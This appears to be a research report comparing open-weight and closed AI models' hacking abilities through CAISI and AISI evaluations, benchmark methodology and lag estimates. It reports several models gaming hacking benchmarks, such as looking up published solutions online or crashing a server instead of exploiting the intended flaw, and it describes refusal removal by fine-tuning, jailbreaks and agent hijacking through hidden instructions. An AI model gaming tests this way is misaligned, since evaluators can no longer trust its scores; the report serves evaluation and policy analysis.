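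Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models has a similar flaw, because each release can pass by adding only a little to what people can already download, while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. They also warned that even small open models might eventually reach High.

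### Why refusal training doesn't last

Fine-tuning can undo refusals because developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting the same weights that hold its skills. The model keeps those skills and only learns when not to use them. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, warned against relying too heavily on methods meant to make refusals harder to train away. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with and without their safeguards for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. The difference was greater for larger models, across a range of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, as one would expect if refusals only hide abilities and larger models have more of them.

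In July 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, reported that the modified open-weight models it discussed had almost no guardrails.

By then, the abilities that refusals were meant to block had become more useful to attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in late January 2026. The evaluators compared it with the leading closed models at the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released within roughly the previous ten weeks. Kimi K2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those are the tasks that matter most to an attacker looking for a new way in, so the ten weeks between releases are not a measure of how far Kimi K2.5 trailed in hacking overall.

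Uren describes the guardrails of open-weight models as ineffective and easy to remove, but doubts that stronger ones would achieve much. A model can't reliably tell a criminal from a security professional, because the two often ask for the same work and differ only in their intentions. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Its hacking tests looked like legitimate practice, and the original gpt-oss refused none of them, while o3 refused 0.7% of the time.

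A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability, as Moonshot later did by removing hacking data, or measure what attackers could do with the whole model. AISI calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases.

At least one other developer has since published such a test. The American company Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, along with a smaller version. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company made variants of both models that complied with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The variants were comparable to existing open-weight models and offered no new help with these tasks. The outside group FAR.AI also tested Inkling's hacking ability before its release.

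Thinking Machines' test was narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training the variants to comply, but not training them to hack, and it gives no scores, so readers can learn little from its account about how much hacking ability a determined attacker could add to Inkling. The company also bases its conclusion mainly on comparing Inkling with other open-weight models, which by July 2026 were much better at hacking than those available when OpenAI released gpt-oss. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models is not enough to make a release safe, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

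## September to December 2025: the first US government comparisons

OpenAI's hacking tests had compared gpt-oss only with the company's own o3. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results comparing gpt-oss with three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and three closed models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously published a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models.

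CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost all of them, and that the gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. On November 6 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. CAISI tested it that month and published the scores in December, in a table that also covered the earlier models except GPT-5-mini.

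### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights instead of sending requests to DeepSeek's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which CAISI downloaded the open-weight models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, but had to reach the closed ones through their developers' services. A company that hosts a model can add filters or hidden instructions, so running the weights directly gives a better idea of what an attacker would get by downloading them.

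CAISI also gave every model the same scaffold and token budget on a given benchmark. Its 2026 tests used a simple scaffold supplied with Inspect, a free testing program from AISI. With a common scaffold, no model can score higher just because evaluators spent longer on its tools. But the scaffold may suit some models better than others, and attackers can choose whichever one works best with their model.

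CAISI sets budgets in weighted tokens, a measure it defined in the September 2025 report. A model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold sends it the whole record of the attempt again before each one. A plain count of tokens would consist almost entirely of this rereading, which takes little computing because the machine can store most of the earlier work. CAISI therefore calculates

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,T$$

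where $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $U$ is its unique input, which counts each piece of text once, and $T$ is its total input, which includes every rereading.

Suppose a model takes 100 steps and writes 50,000 tokens, and the record has grown to 150,000 tokens by the end. If the record grows steadily, the model reads about 75,000 tokens per step, or 7.5 million altogether. The attempt uses

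$$50{,}000 + 0.23 \times 150{,}000 + 0.02 \times 7{,}500{,}000 = 234{,}500$$

weighted tokens. An attempt twice as long would write twice as much and produce a record twice the size, but total input would quadruple to 30 million, because there would be twice as many steps and each would involve twice as much reading. That attempt would use 769,000 weighted tokens, more than three times as many as the shorter one.

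The weights are close to the relative prices of some commercial models. In the price list that CAISI used in 2026, OpenAI charged 17% of GPT-5.4 mini's output price for new input and 1.7% for stored input. A weighted budget thus gives each model roughly the same amount of computing, adjusted for the kind of work, but too little to reach its best possible score. For a later set of hacking puzzles, CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that closed models kept solving additional puzzles after tens of millions of ordinary tokens, so scores under CAISI's budgets probably understate what the stronger models could do.

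### What Cybench and CVE-Bench ask of a model

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from past competitions for human hackers. Its code and full records of its test runs are public, so anyone can repeat a Cybench test on a downloaded model. *Cybench* (2024) argues for this release on the grounds that its own tests revealed no significant risks and that openness would help defenders more than attackers.

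In CVE-Bench, the model has to write an exploit for a flaw in real software that is listed as a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to CAISI, the exploit works if it causes a particular effect on a server running the flawed program, such as creating a certain file or making the server stop responding. A scoring program checks the server throughout the attempt. CAISI's own version of the benchmark combines some of the public tasks with private ones.

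The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, according to results CAISI published in December. The last three columns are for comparison. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge.

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
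| GPT-5 (closed) | 73.5 | 65.6 | 63.0 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 46.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 90.2 |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 49.5 | 42.2 | 42.6 | 71.2 | 85.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 40.0 | 50.5 | 56.2 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) | 40.0 | 36.7 | 54.8 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open-weight) | 35.5 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 81.3 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 16.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 72.6 | 87.5 |

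Both hacking tests are small. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, which is too large to tell whether gpt-oss or Opus 4 is better at it. GPT-5's lead of 33.5 points over V3.1 is too large for chance to explain. CVE-Bench is less reliable for comparing models. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks when CAISI checked its records for cheating in November 2025, so each task was worth almost seven points.

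That check found two kinds of cheating that favoured closed models. Many Cybench puzzles have published solutions, and the models could reach the internet. GPT-5 found an answer online three times and o3 once, and CAISI found no other model that succeeded this way. On CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect without using the intended flaw. For example, GPT-4o took down a server by flooding it with data. The five models that CAISI names as cheating, including Opus 4, are all closed American models.

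CAISI had collected these records for other purposes, so the cases may not come from the runs in the table. Even if they do, and each of GPT-5's three cases accounts for a whole solved puzzle, removing them would lower its Cybench score only to 66%, still 26 points above V3.1's. Opus 4's CVE-Bench score is more doubtful, but GPT-5 scored almost the same, and CAISI does not name it among the models that bypassed the flaws. Cheating may have widened the measured gap somewhat, but there would still be a gap without it.

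### A wider gap in hacking than in knowledge

GPT-5 and V3.1 were less than one percentage point apart on MMLU-Pro and 33.5 points apart on Cybench. This comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast, because two models that both score about 90% can't differ by much. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, is fairer. GPT-5's odds of solving a Cybench puzzle were about 4.2 times V3.1's, while its odds of answering correctly were 1.7 times V3.1's on GPQA and only 1.1 times on MMLU-Pro.

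The gap in hacking was less exceptional when compared with the gap in mathematics. On OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of advanced school problems, GPT-5 scored 91.9% and V3.1 scored 77.6%, so GPT-5's odds of a correct answer were 3.3 times as high. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, its odds were 1.8 times as high. Chinese open-weight models had nearly caught up in answering factual questions, but they still trailed in solving hard problems and were furthest behind in hacking.

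Kimi K2 Thinking narrowed some of these gaps but not all. It beat GPT-5 on the Stanford problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, and came within half a point of it on MMLU-Pro. Its Cybench score was identical to V3.1's, though it beat V3.1 on CVE-Bench by the equivalent of about two tasks. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were already three and six months old when it came out.

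These results also help to show whether gpt-oss gave attackers a better tool than they already had, which OpenAI's own tests left open. It scored 14 points higher on Cybench and six points higher on CVE-Bench than R1-0528, the strongest DeepSeek reasoning model available before it. CAISI did not test the older Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, which OpenAI had used for comparison in biology, so gpt-oss may not have been the best open-weight hacking model of August 2025. It probably still moved the open-weight frontier forward, though OpenAI was right that it trailed the best closed models.

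The gpt-oss scores also help separate the effect of openness from that of nationality. CAISI framed its study as a contest between American and Chinese models, and most of the open-weight models it tested were Chinese. But OpenAI released both the open-weight gpt-oss and the closed GPT-5 in the same month, and gpt-oss scored 24 points lower on Cybench. So a large part of the gap existed within a single American company, which had chosen to publish a model small enough to run on one processor and to keep its strongest model closed.

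General knowledge doesn't explain which models did well, either. Of the seven models in the table, gpt-oss had the lowest scores on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but it solved more Cybench puzzles than any other open-weight model. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained it heavily to use tools. That can't be the whole explanation, because V3.1 beat gpt-oss by 12 points at repairing software, which also requires running commands and reading the results. OpenAI's training may also have included more security work than DeepSeek's, but we can't confirm that from these scores.

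### Why R1's score doubled

In the four months between R1 and its May update, R1-0528, the Cybench score rose from 16.7% to 35.5%, or from about seven puzzles to 14. CAISI compared finished models and did not isolate the cause of the gain. Better reasoning, which R1 had developed through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, may have contributed, but so could changes in training data, the ability to call tools or how reliably the model follows a required format.

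R1's mathematics scores also rose, from 58.3% to 73.3% on OTIS-AIME and from 75.0% to 87.6% on the Stanford problems. These problems need no tools, so better tool use alone should not have raised the scores. The odds of success roughly doubled on both mathematics tests and rose by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on Cybench. R1 gained only 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge. This pattern fits an improvement in reasoning that also helped with hacking, but better tool use could account for part of the gains on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

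The scaffold may also partly explain R1's low starting score. If the January model handled tools as badly in CAISI's tests as it had in METR's, its 16.7% understates what it knew about hacking, and some of the later gain came from better tool use rather than security skill. METR gave both versions the same budget of 8 million tokens per run and found a much smaller difference in how long a task each could complete, but it spent only about one working day adapting its setup to each model.

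On CVE-Bench the gain was 9.3 points, or less than one and a half tasks. The evidence that an update doubled an open-weight model's hacking ability within four months therefore comes mainly from its solving about seven more Cybench puzzles.

### Willingness to help is not skill

The misuse results drew the most attention. CAISI gave models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's refusals. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds.

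These figures measure whether a model agrees to write an attack, not whether it can write one that works. R1-0528, for example, was far more willing than the American models but solved fewer Cybench puzzles than gpt-oss, Opus 4 or GPT-5.

A determined attacker who has the weights can also remove a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI acknowledged in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

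CAISI also measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow such instructions, and in simulations hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Ticong is referring to this weakness when describing DeepSeek's models as easier to hack. It endangers people who use the models, but is unrelated to how well the models can attack other systems.

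### The dispute over politics and method

President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and his administration presented the September results as a national victory. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

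Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), called the report a "political hit piece". Hartford develops models with their refusals removed, so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections deserve an answer. One is that CAISI relied partly on private benchmarks, which nobody else can check. Another is that it should have tested other open models, such as Meta's Llama and Mistral's models, because weak safeguards might be common to open models rather than specific to DeepSeek. Hartford also accuses NIST of confusing the risks of sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China with those of running the weights locally.

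CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, which answers the last of these objections for the hacking scores. The objection to private tests has some force, but a model can't have seen the answers to a private test in training or look them up during it. GPT-5's searches for Cybench solutions show why that matters. The most striking hacking result comes from Cybench, which is public. The weights of all five open-weight models in the table are public too, so a sceptic with enough computing power could rerun most of the comparison.

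Hartford complains that NIST compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the sample included gpt-oss, and elsewhere the same essay describes gpt-oss-120b as very easy to jailbreak. Still, because gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model in the sample, CAISI could not tell how much of the difference in refusals came from Chinese developers' choices and how much from the habits of open-weight developers generally. This criticism applies less to the hacking scores, which measure what each model did on a fixed set of tasks, though they do depend on which models and tasks CAISI chose.

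An evaluator can bias a comparison by picking its benchmarks after seeing the results. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmark suite in advance when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 2026, but that statement doesn't cover the September 2025 test. Some evidence from 2025 does suggest good faith. Two months after the DeepSeek report, CAISI published its findings about cheating even though they cast doubt on American models' scores. Its December assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking was measured in tone and acknowledged the growing depth of China's AI industry.

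Political control over publication may have done more harm than political language. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in the Just Security article that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results sat unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. By the time the public saw CAISI's scores for R1, DeepSeek had released R1-0528, which solved twice as many Cybench puzzles. CAISI was faster with Kimi K2 Thinking, publishing its results five weeks after the model's release.

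## Early 2026: closed models jump ahead, and evaluators turn scores into months

CAISI reported its 2025 comparisons in percentage points. A 33-point gap on Cybench shows which model is better, but network defenders want to know how soon attackers will have an open-weight model as good as today's closed ones. From late 2025, several evaluators tried to estimate this by converting scores into months of lag. Over the same period, the best closed models began to improve faster, which makes that lag harder to interpret.

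### How fast closed models were improving

AISI tracks progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. It timed experts on over a third of its short hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to complete four out of five similar tasks of that length.

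AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models' 50% horizon was under ten minutes at the start of 2023 but had passed an hour by the middle of 2025. That meant a doubling about every eight months, which AISI considered an upper limit, so progress may have been faster. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI had lowered its estimate by February 2026 to 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the old rate and nearly sixfold at the new one. Leaving out any single model moves the new estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

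OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first model the company treated as High for hacking, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

A larger jump came in April. On the 7th, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure important software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial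 range, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed the same month, completed The Last Ones three times in ten.

Both models were far above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI's short tasks were too easy to measure how far. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later combined about 15 hacking tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

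### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose the horizon of the best closed models doubles every $d$ months and the best open-weight model trails them by $L$ months. The closed models' horizon is then longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

With an eight-month lag and a doubling time of eight months, closed models' horizon is twice as long as open-weight models'. If the doubling time falls to 4.7 months and the lag stays the same, it is about 3.3 times as long. Open-weight developers could therefore stay eight months behind while their models went from half the closed models' horizon to less than a third of it.

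The gap in hours grows even if the doubling time never changes. A closed model with a one-hour horizon is 30 minutes ahead of an open-weight model with half that horizon. After both horizons double four times, the closed model can manage 16-hour tasks and the open-weight model 8-hour ones.

Measuring lag in months can also hide a sudden jump in ability. If a new open-weight model matches a closed model from eight months earlier, its lag is eight months, however much closed models have improved since. The release of Mythos Preview could not change that number, even though it greatly widened the gap in ability between the best open and closed models. To detect such a jump, evaluators need to measure ability as well as lag.

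### Item response theory: one scale for models and tasks

CAISI gets both from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory uses students' answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, on the same scale. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. With this method, CAISI can also compare models that were not all given the same tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

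In CAISI's version, model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. For its overall ratings, CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can't dominate the result.

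The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. If two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty and leaves only the difference in ability. CAISI stretches the scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds:

$$\frac{\text{odds for model A}}{\text{odds for model B}} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

where $R$ is a model's rating in points. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that model had a rating of 800 and GPT-5.5 had 1260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds were $10^{1.15}$, or about 14, times as high. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it should solve the task about 93% of the time. If V4-Pro solves a harder task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

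This is the simplest form of the theory, with one number per model and one per task. CAISI chose it for that simplicity and because it predicts results well. But it assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a single rating in between, which misrepresents both skills. CAISI's later work partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for hacking.

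### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro

CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026, the month DeepSeek released it, and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Across nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, V4-Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The table gives percentage scores on six of the benchmarks, with the overall ratings in the last row. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

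| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| GPQA (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
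| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 was widest in hacking, at 39 percentage points. CAISI measured hacking with CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges it took from a security training platform developed by Arizona State University. V4-Pro's estimated score matched that of GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

V4-Pro's 32% is an estimate because CAISI used its results on only some of the challenges. Item response theory can fill in the rest. It estimates V4-Pro's ability from the challenges it attempted and the difficulty of the remaining ones from other models' results, then calculates V4-Pro's chance of solving each. This works only if the challenges that are hard for other models are also hard for V4-Pro. CAISI gives a standard error of 2.7 points for GPT-5.5's score but none for V4-Pro's. The estimate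 would have to be badly wrong to erase a 39-point gap, but it isn't good enough to tell whether V4-Pro or GPT-5.4 mini is the better hacker.

On this benchmark GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4-Pro's, well short of the factor of 14 that the overall ratings imply. The factor of 14 applies to a single task. Across a whole benchmark, both models solve most of the easiest challenges and fail most of the hardest, which brings their average scores closer together. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean V4-Pro was better at hacking than at other things.

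CAISI's margin of error for V4-Pro's overall rating is 28 points either way. If GPT-5 was roughly level with V4-Pro, OpenAI's best public model gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag by much more.

### Why DeepSeek's own figures showed a smaller gap

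DeepSeek's published results showed V4-Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly because they used different tests. V4-Pro did much worse than the leading American models on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 questions, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. A fault in CAISI's setup is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA.

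The measured gap in software skill depends heavily on the choice of test. V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test that developers commonly report, and by 34 on PortBench, which is private. The tests involve different work, so secrecy may not fully explain the difference. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind, compared with four to six months on public ones. It suggests that open-weight developers fail to remove all the test questions from their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both.

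None of those 17 benchmarks is mainly about hacking, and the private figure may be too high. To protect private questions, evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose setups can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running V4-Pro on its own servers. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which could inflate its models' scores.

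Leaked questions can't fully explain the hacking result either. CAISI describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as a public benchmark, so DeepSeek could have trained for it, yet V4-Pro still did poorly. DeepSeek may have paid little attention to a test that few people report, or V4-Pro may really have been weaker at long, interactive tasks.

Critics also questioned CAISI's choice of tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying roughly constant. The article adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, but an evaluator can still choose a list that it expects to favor one side.

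AISI had already found a similar disagreement in its December 2025 report, without CAISI's data. Open models were four months behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index, but up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. AISI said this might be because developers who trail the leaders tune their models more heavily to mainstream benchmarks, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks that require many actions. If the second explanation is right, the larger figure is the better guide to hacking, because real attacks are long tasks that require many actions.

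Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects more broadly that a single figure for the gap hides which abilities open models have matched. CAISI's eight-month figure averages five subjects, and V4-Pro was close to the best models in mathematics but far behind them in hacking. Yet on AISI's short hacking tasks it was only five months behind. It was weak compared with GPT-5.5, but closed models had improved so quickly that the ones it matched were still fairly recent.

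### Time horizons and the effect of the token budget

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the lag with time horizons. Its study grew out of earlier work described in *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025). In June 2025, Peters used five benchmarks, with one attempt per task, and found that the best models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, which was doubling roughly every five months.

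At about the same time, AISI put the horizon at over an hour. Both figures are for 50% success, so the tenfold difference must come from the tasks, the testing conditions or the estimates of human time. A horizon in hours therefore means little outside the test that produced it. Doubling times and lags are safer to compare, because they stay the same even if every horizon is ten times too long.

The later study used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped to calibrate how long they take a person. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists seven benchmarks, from simple terminal commands to Cybench and CyberGym. Lyptus followed METR's method, which fits a curve of the form

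$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to CAISI's formula, but the difficulty of a task comes from human working time instead of from the results of other models. That makes the scale easier to understand, though some tasks that people do quickly are hard for a model and some slow ones are easy.

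Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3-Codex had one of 3.1 hours. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. The newest open-weight model Lyptus tested was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) called it the leading open-weight model that February. Lyptus found that GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months.

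The lag equals the doubling time, apparently by coincidence, so a model that far behind the trend has half the trend's horizon. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were above the trend, so GLM-5 was probably more than one doubling time behind them.

Lyptus measured all these horizons with a budget of two million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the recent doubling rate Lyptus found. The larger budget raised the model's result by more than open models' measured lag. Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from the second try.

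AISI's tests showed that newer models gain more from extra tokens. If closed models also gain more than open-weight ones, tests with a small token budget understate the lag for an attacker who uses more. The size of the understatement depends on how well GLM-5 would have done with ten million tokens.

AISI says it keeps its 2.5-million-token limit so it can compare new models with old ones, and because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit restricts attackers with better scaffolds less. In one AISI experiment, a better scaffold matched a basic one's success rate with about 13% of the tokens.

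V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore often afford more attempts with V4-Pro than with a closed model of similar ability.

### Matching models by score

The simplest method, which AISI used for V4-Pro's hacking score, is to count back to the release of a closed model with about the same score. It requires no fitted curve, but the closed model has to be the first to reach that score, not just the one with the nearest score. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.4 mini has the rating closest to V4-Pro's, but counting from its release would make the lag far too short, because OpenAI had reached that level with GPT-5 the previous August.

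*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag at set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds that OpenAI's o1-preview had already crossed, each with a lag of 4.3 months.

The rule works only if someone has tested the models likely to have crossed first. Many benchmarks lack results for important models, and the analysis relied largely on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which thresholds to keep, though its human authors overruled some of those judgements. The first model past a threshold has also often had an unusually good run. Benchmarks tend to test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at an early lucky result, which makes the lag look longer.

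The lags discussed so far measure how long ago closed models were as good as a given open-weight model. Defenders usually want to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match today's best closed model. In April 2026 nobody could measure that for Mythos Preview, because no open-weight model had matched it yet. The analysis counts a threshold only once an open-weight model has crossed it, so that spring's estimates of the lag left out the largest jump in closed models' hacking ability.

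The analysis uses the backward-looking lag because it is the one people can measure now. Recent figures are also comparable with older ones, because both include only cases where open-weight models have already caught up. That makes the method suitable for tracking how the lag has changed, but a past lag of eight months does not guarantee that open-weight models will match Mythos Preview in eight months.

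The estimated lag can also depend on which closed models an evaluator includes. The chart in CAISI's V4-Pro evaluation covered only models that anyone could use, so it left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced before V4-Pro came out. This didn't affect the top score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, because Mythos Preview solved 66% of the challenges, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5, according to results CAISI published in July. But Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, scoring 57% on ExploitBench compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, so a lag based on that skill would depend heavily on whether it was included.

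Leaving out restricted models makes sense for comparing what ordinary customers can use, but it makes estimates of preparation time start from the wrong date for some defenders. The organisations that received Mythos Preview in April could start looking for flaws in their own systems straight away, while everyone else had to wait for their fixes or for a public model of similar ability.

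## June and July 2026: GLM-5.2 and an estimated lag of four to seven months

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking, but AISI found it the most capable open-weight model at the time, and CAISI thought it probably was. In July AISI used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro to make its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It put the lag at four to seven months, depending on the test. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

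According to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheap to run for its size. It can take in a million tokens at once, five times as many as before, which in principle makes it suitable for long attacks.

### Four months behind on short tasks

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February, so its lag was four months. V4-Pro had a lag of five months.

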